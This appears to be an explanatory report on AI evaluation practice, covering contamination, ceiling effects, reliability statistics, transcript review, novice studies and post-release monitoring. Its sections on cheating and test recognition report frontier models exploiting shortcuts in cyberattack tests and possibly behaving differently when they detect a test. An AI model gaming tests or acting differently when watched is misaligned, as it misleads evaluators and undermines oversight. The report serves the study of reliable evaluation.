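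The analysis also found patterns that an average score would hide. Models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and the other about logical arguments. They tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, but were more likely to vary their answers to the same argument question between attempts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. AISI grades its cyberattack tasks by the experience a person would need, so it would be worth checking whether those grades are also only weakly related to how hard the tasks are for models.

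HiBayES (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a similar framework from AISI researchers, uses hierarchical models, which let a tester combine evidence from related groups of tasks. Suppose a model solves all three tasks in one category and about half of the tasks elsewhere. Estimating its success rate in that category at 100% would be unwise. If the evidence from the other categories is given the same weight as four tasks, two of them solved, the estimate is (3 + 2)/(3 + 4), or 71%. This method is useful for government tests with few long tasks, provided that the categories are related.

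### Test questions in the training data

A student who has seen the exam paper may get a high mark without knowing the subject. The same can happen if a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, a problem called contamination. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and would otherwise get a share a of the questions right, its score is

score = m + (1 − m) · a

A model that would normally score 60% on a test will score 70% if it has memorised a quarter of the answers. The tester cannot tell from the score alone how much is due to memorisation, but can compare it with the model's score on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues cite a study that did this for GSM8K and found that models did significantly worse on the new questions, which suggests that contamination had raised their scores on the original ones.

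Developers can cause a similar problem without training on any of the questions. If they keep the training methods that improve a popular benchmark and drop the others, their models will gradually become better suited to that benchmark than to the work it is meant to represent.

Testers can avoid most contamination by keeping their questions secret or writing new ones. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

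Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if they try many prompts on the same questions and report the best result, because some of the improvement will be luck. The network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions to find a good prompt and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. But with a benchmark of 100 questions, that might leave only 25 for the final score, and a model that got about half of them right would have a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70%. The network says these percentages are only a starting point, and that larger benchmarks can use a smaller share of their questions to find the prompt.

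### Scores at the ceiling

Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can no longer show which one is better. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said these scores had reached the limit of what the tests could measure. ARC-AGI-3 was only a few months old, so even a new benchmark may not be useful for long.

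Large differences in reliability can remain after scores reach the ceiling. Suppose one model fails 2% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. The first fails 20 times as often, but on a test of 50 questions it will still get a perfect score more than a third of the time. METR suggests a scale on which such differences are easier to see:

reliability = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. The first model gets 1.7 and the second gets 3. This only changes how the result looks, however. To measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tester still needs thousands of attempts.

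Mistakes in the questions also limit how high a model can score. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score 97%. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had reviewed the quality of several benchmarks. Epoch AI verified one, judged three to be flawed, and found too little information to assess four others.

### Cheating

A model can also get a high score by exploiting a weakness in the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or the testers did not intend to allow. AISI does not assume that the model means to deceive anyone. NIST (2025) points out that the tester's intent is what matters for the measurement. If the model finds the answer in a way that would not work outside the test, its score does not show that it has the ability being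 tested. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the rules.

AISI used another language model to search the records of its cyberattack tests for cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as minimums because the search may have missed some cases. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a lot.

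Testers then have to decide how to count the attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, a model solves the task properly in 40, gets the answer by cheating in 14 and fails in 46. Its score is 54% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 47% if the 14 attempts are left out. None of these scores is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the 14 properly if the shortcut had not been there. The best solution is to remove the shortcut and run the test again.

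According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's staff check the records of its own published tests by hand, and to their knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it has reported. But they can only rule out cheating they can recognise. The checks also take time, which is a problem when officials have only a few weeks before a release.

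### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if the prompt contains clues that it is being tested. Its results might then not apply to ordinary use, where such clues are usually missing. The network advises testers to report any model output that refers to being tested, and to discuss how this could affect the results.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic's studies of activations suggest. The network considers measuring such recognition an open research problem. Interpretability methods can help, but they still sometimes give wrong results.

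A model's recognition that it is being tested affects some results more than others. A model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. But a model that refuses a harmful request during a test may not refuse it in ordinary use, and a model that fails a task may have lacked the ability or may not have used it. Testers should therefore be more cautious about reassuring results than about alarming ones. More realistic tests make recognition less likely, but testers cannot be sure they have removed every clue.

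### Abilities nobody thought to test

Better statistics and more realistic tasks make a test more accurate, but they do not reveal abilities that the test leaves out. No reading test would have measured how well GPT-2 could translate French. Models trained on insecure code could have passed many programming tests while giving malicious advice on other subjects. Testers have several partial remedies, some much better than others at finding something new.

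#### Expert probing

Experts who explore a model without a fixed list of questions can follow up anything odd straight away. NIST uses this approach in ARIA, a programme that combines ordinary model tests with red-teaming and trials in which people use the system in realistic settings. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST expects red-teaming and these trials to reveal previously unknown effects.

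The results depend on who does the testing, and it is hard to know how many problems the testers missed. They could estimate this with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 problems and a second team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so its 15 are probably about half of all the problems, and the total is about 30. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five. The number left is probably higher, because experts with similar training tend to look in the same places.

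#### Reading transcripts

Testers can also learn more from tests they have already run by reading the transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did. A transcript may show that the agent failed only because a tool was broken, or that it used a skill the test was not designed to measure. NIST recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating and for more basic faults in the test.

Test transcripts are hard to review because there is so much text. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each tried 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Many had more than 10,000 words. If the average were 10,000, one person reading 250 words a minute would need over 4,000 hours to read them all, or about two years of full-time work.

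AI models can do much of this reading, and NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* discusses tools for it. Searching for known kinds of behaviour is easier to automate than searching for surprising ones. The network advises checking the tools against human judgements on a sample of transcripts. Transcripts contain only what happened during the test, so an ability that no task required will probably not appear in them.

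#### Studies with novices

Studies that compare beginners who use a model with beginners who don't, such as AISI's study of plans for recovering a virus, come closer to measuring the actual danger than benchmarks do.

These studies need many people unless the effect is large. Suppose 20% of beginners succeed using only the internet. If a model raises this to 54%, a study with about 30 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model raises it only to 30%, the study needs about 290 people in each group. By the time researchers have recruited that many people and analysed the results, the developer may have released a better model. Because researchers have to choose the task in advance, this method is good for measuring a suspected danger but poor for discovering a new one.

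#### Monitoring after release

Users give a model far more varied tasks than any tester could invent. If a dangerous behaviour occurs once in 100,000 uses, sixty tests have a 0.06% chance of revealing it, but it would occur about ten times in a million real uses. Someone would still have to notice it while respecting users' privacy.

In March 2026, NIST published a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues on the challenges of monitoring AI systems in use, based on workshops with practitioners and a review of earlier research. The main drawback of monitoring for dangerous abilities is that developers may discover one only after it has caused harm. They also cannot monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

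#### Testing new versions

Repeating the same tests on each new version would reveal a sudden change in a known ability, as when AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Repetition alone does not find new kinds of ability. But if an expert, a transcript or a user reveals something unexpected, testers can write a test for it and run it on every later model, so the programme covers more over time. Old questions gradually become less useful because developers may train on them or models may reach the maximum score, so testers also have to keep writing new ones.

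Expert probing before a release and monitoring afterwards are the best of these methods for finding a capability that nobody has named. Novice studies and repeated tests are better at measuring how serious a discovery is.

### What testers agree on

The governments in the international network agree on much of the basic procedure. Testers should decide why they are testing before they choose a test, and define what it should measure. They should record the model version and settings, state the uncertainty, and keep the questions for the final score separate from those they use to improve the prompt. If a language model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades. The network also recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their plan before they start. This makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

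NIST addresses similar issues in voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which it presented in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The agency asked for comments by the end of March. Princeton University researchers responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which drew on their work on the reliability of agents.

Members of the network agree less on what to do when time and money are short. They have not settled whether a cheaper version of a test, using less computing power, counts as good practice, or which steps a small organisation should put first. An earlier summary, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists other questions on which members had not agreed: whether every test needs a theory of how the ability could lead to harm, how much testers should publish, and how to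 test a whole product instead of only the model inside it.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that some members have since proposed. France's institute recommends starting with the decision that the test will inform, and asking which results would change it. Testers can then run a quick, cheap test and continue only if it finds something. This saves money, but quick tests are the most likely to miss an ability that needs a long attempt. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible, except details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute recommends testing whole systems in realistic conditions.

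The network's guide covers only automated tests that use existing questions, and it does not cover how to interpret the results. It leaves out red-teaming, novice studies and most of the special problems of testing agents. The network may cover these in later guides, and its members plan to give particular attention to agents next. For now, their shared guidance is most detailed for standard benchmarks and includes little on the methods most likely to find an unexpected capability.
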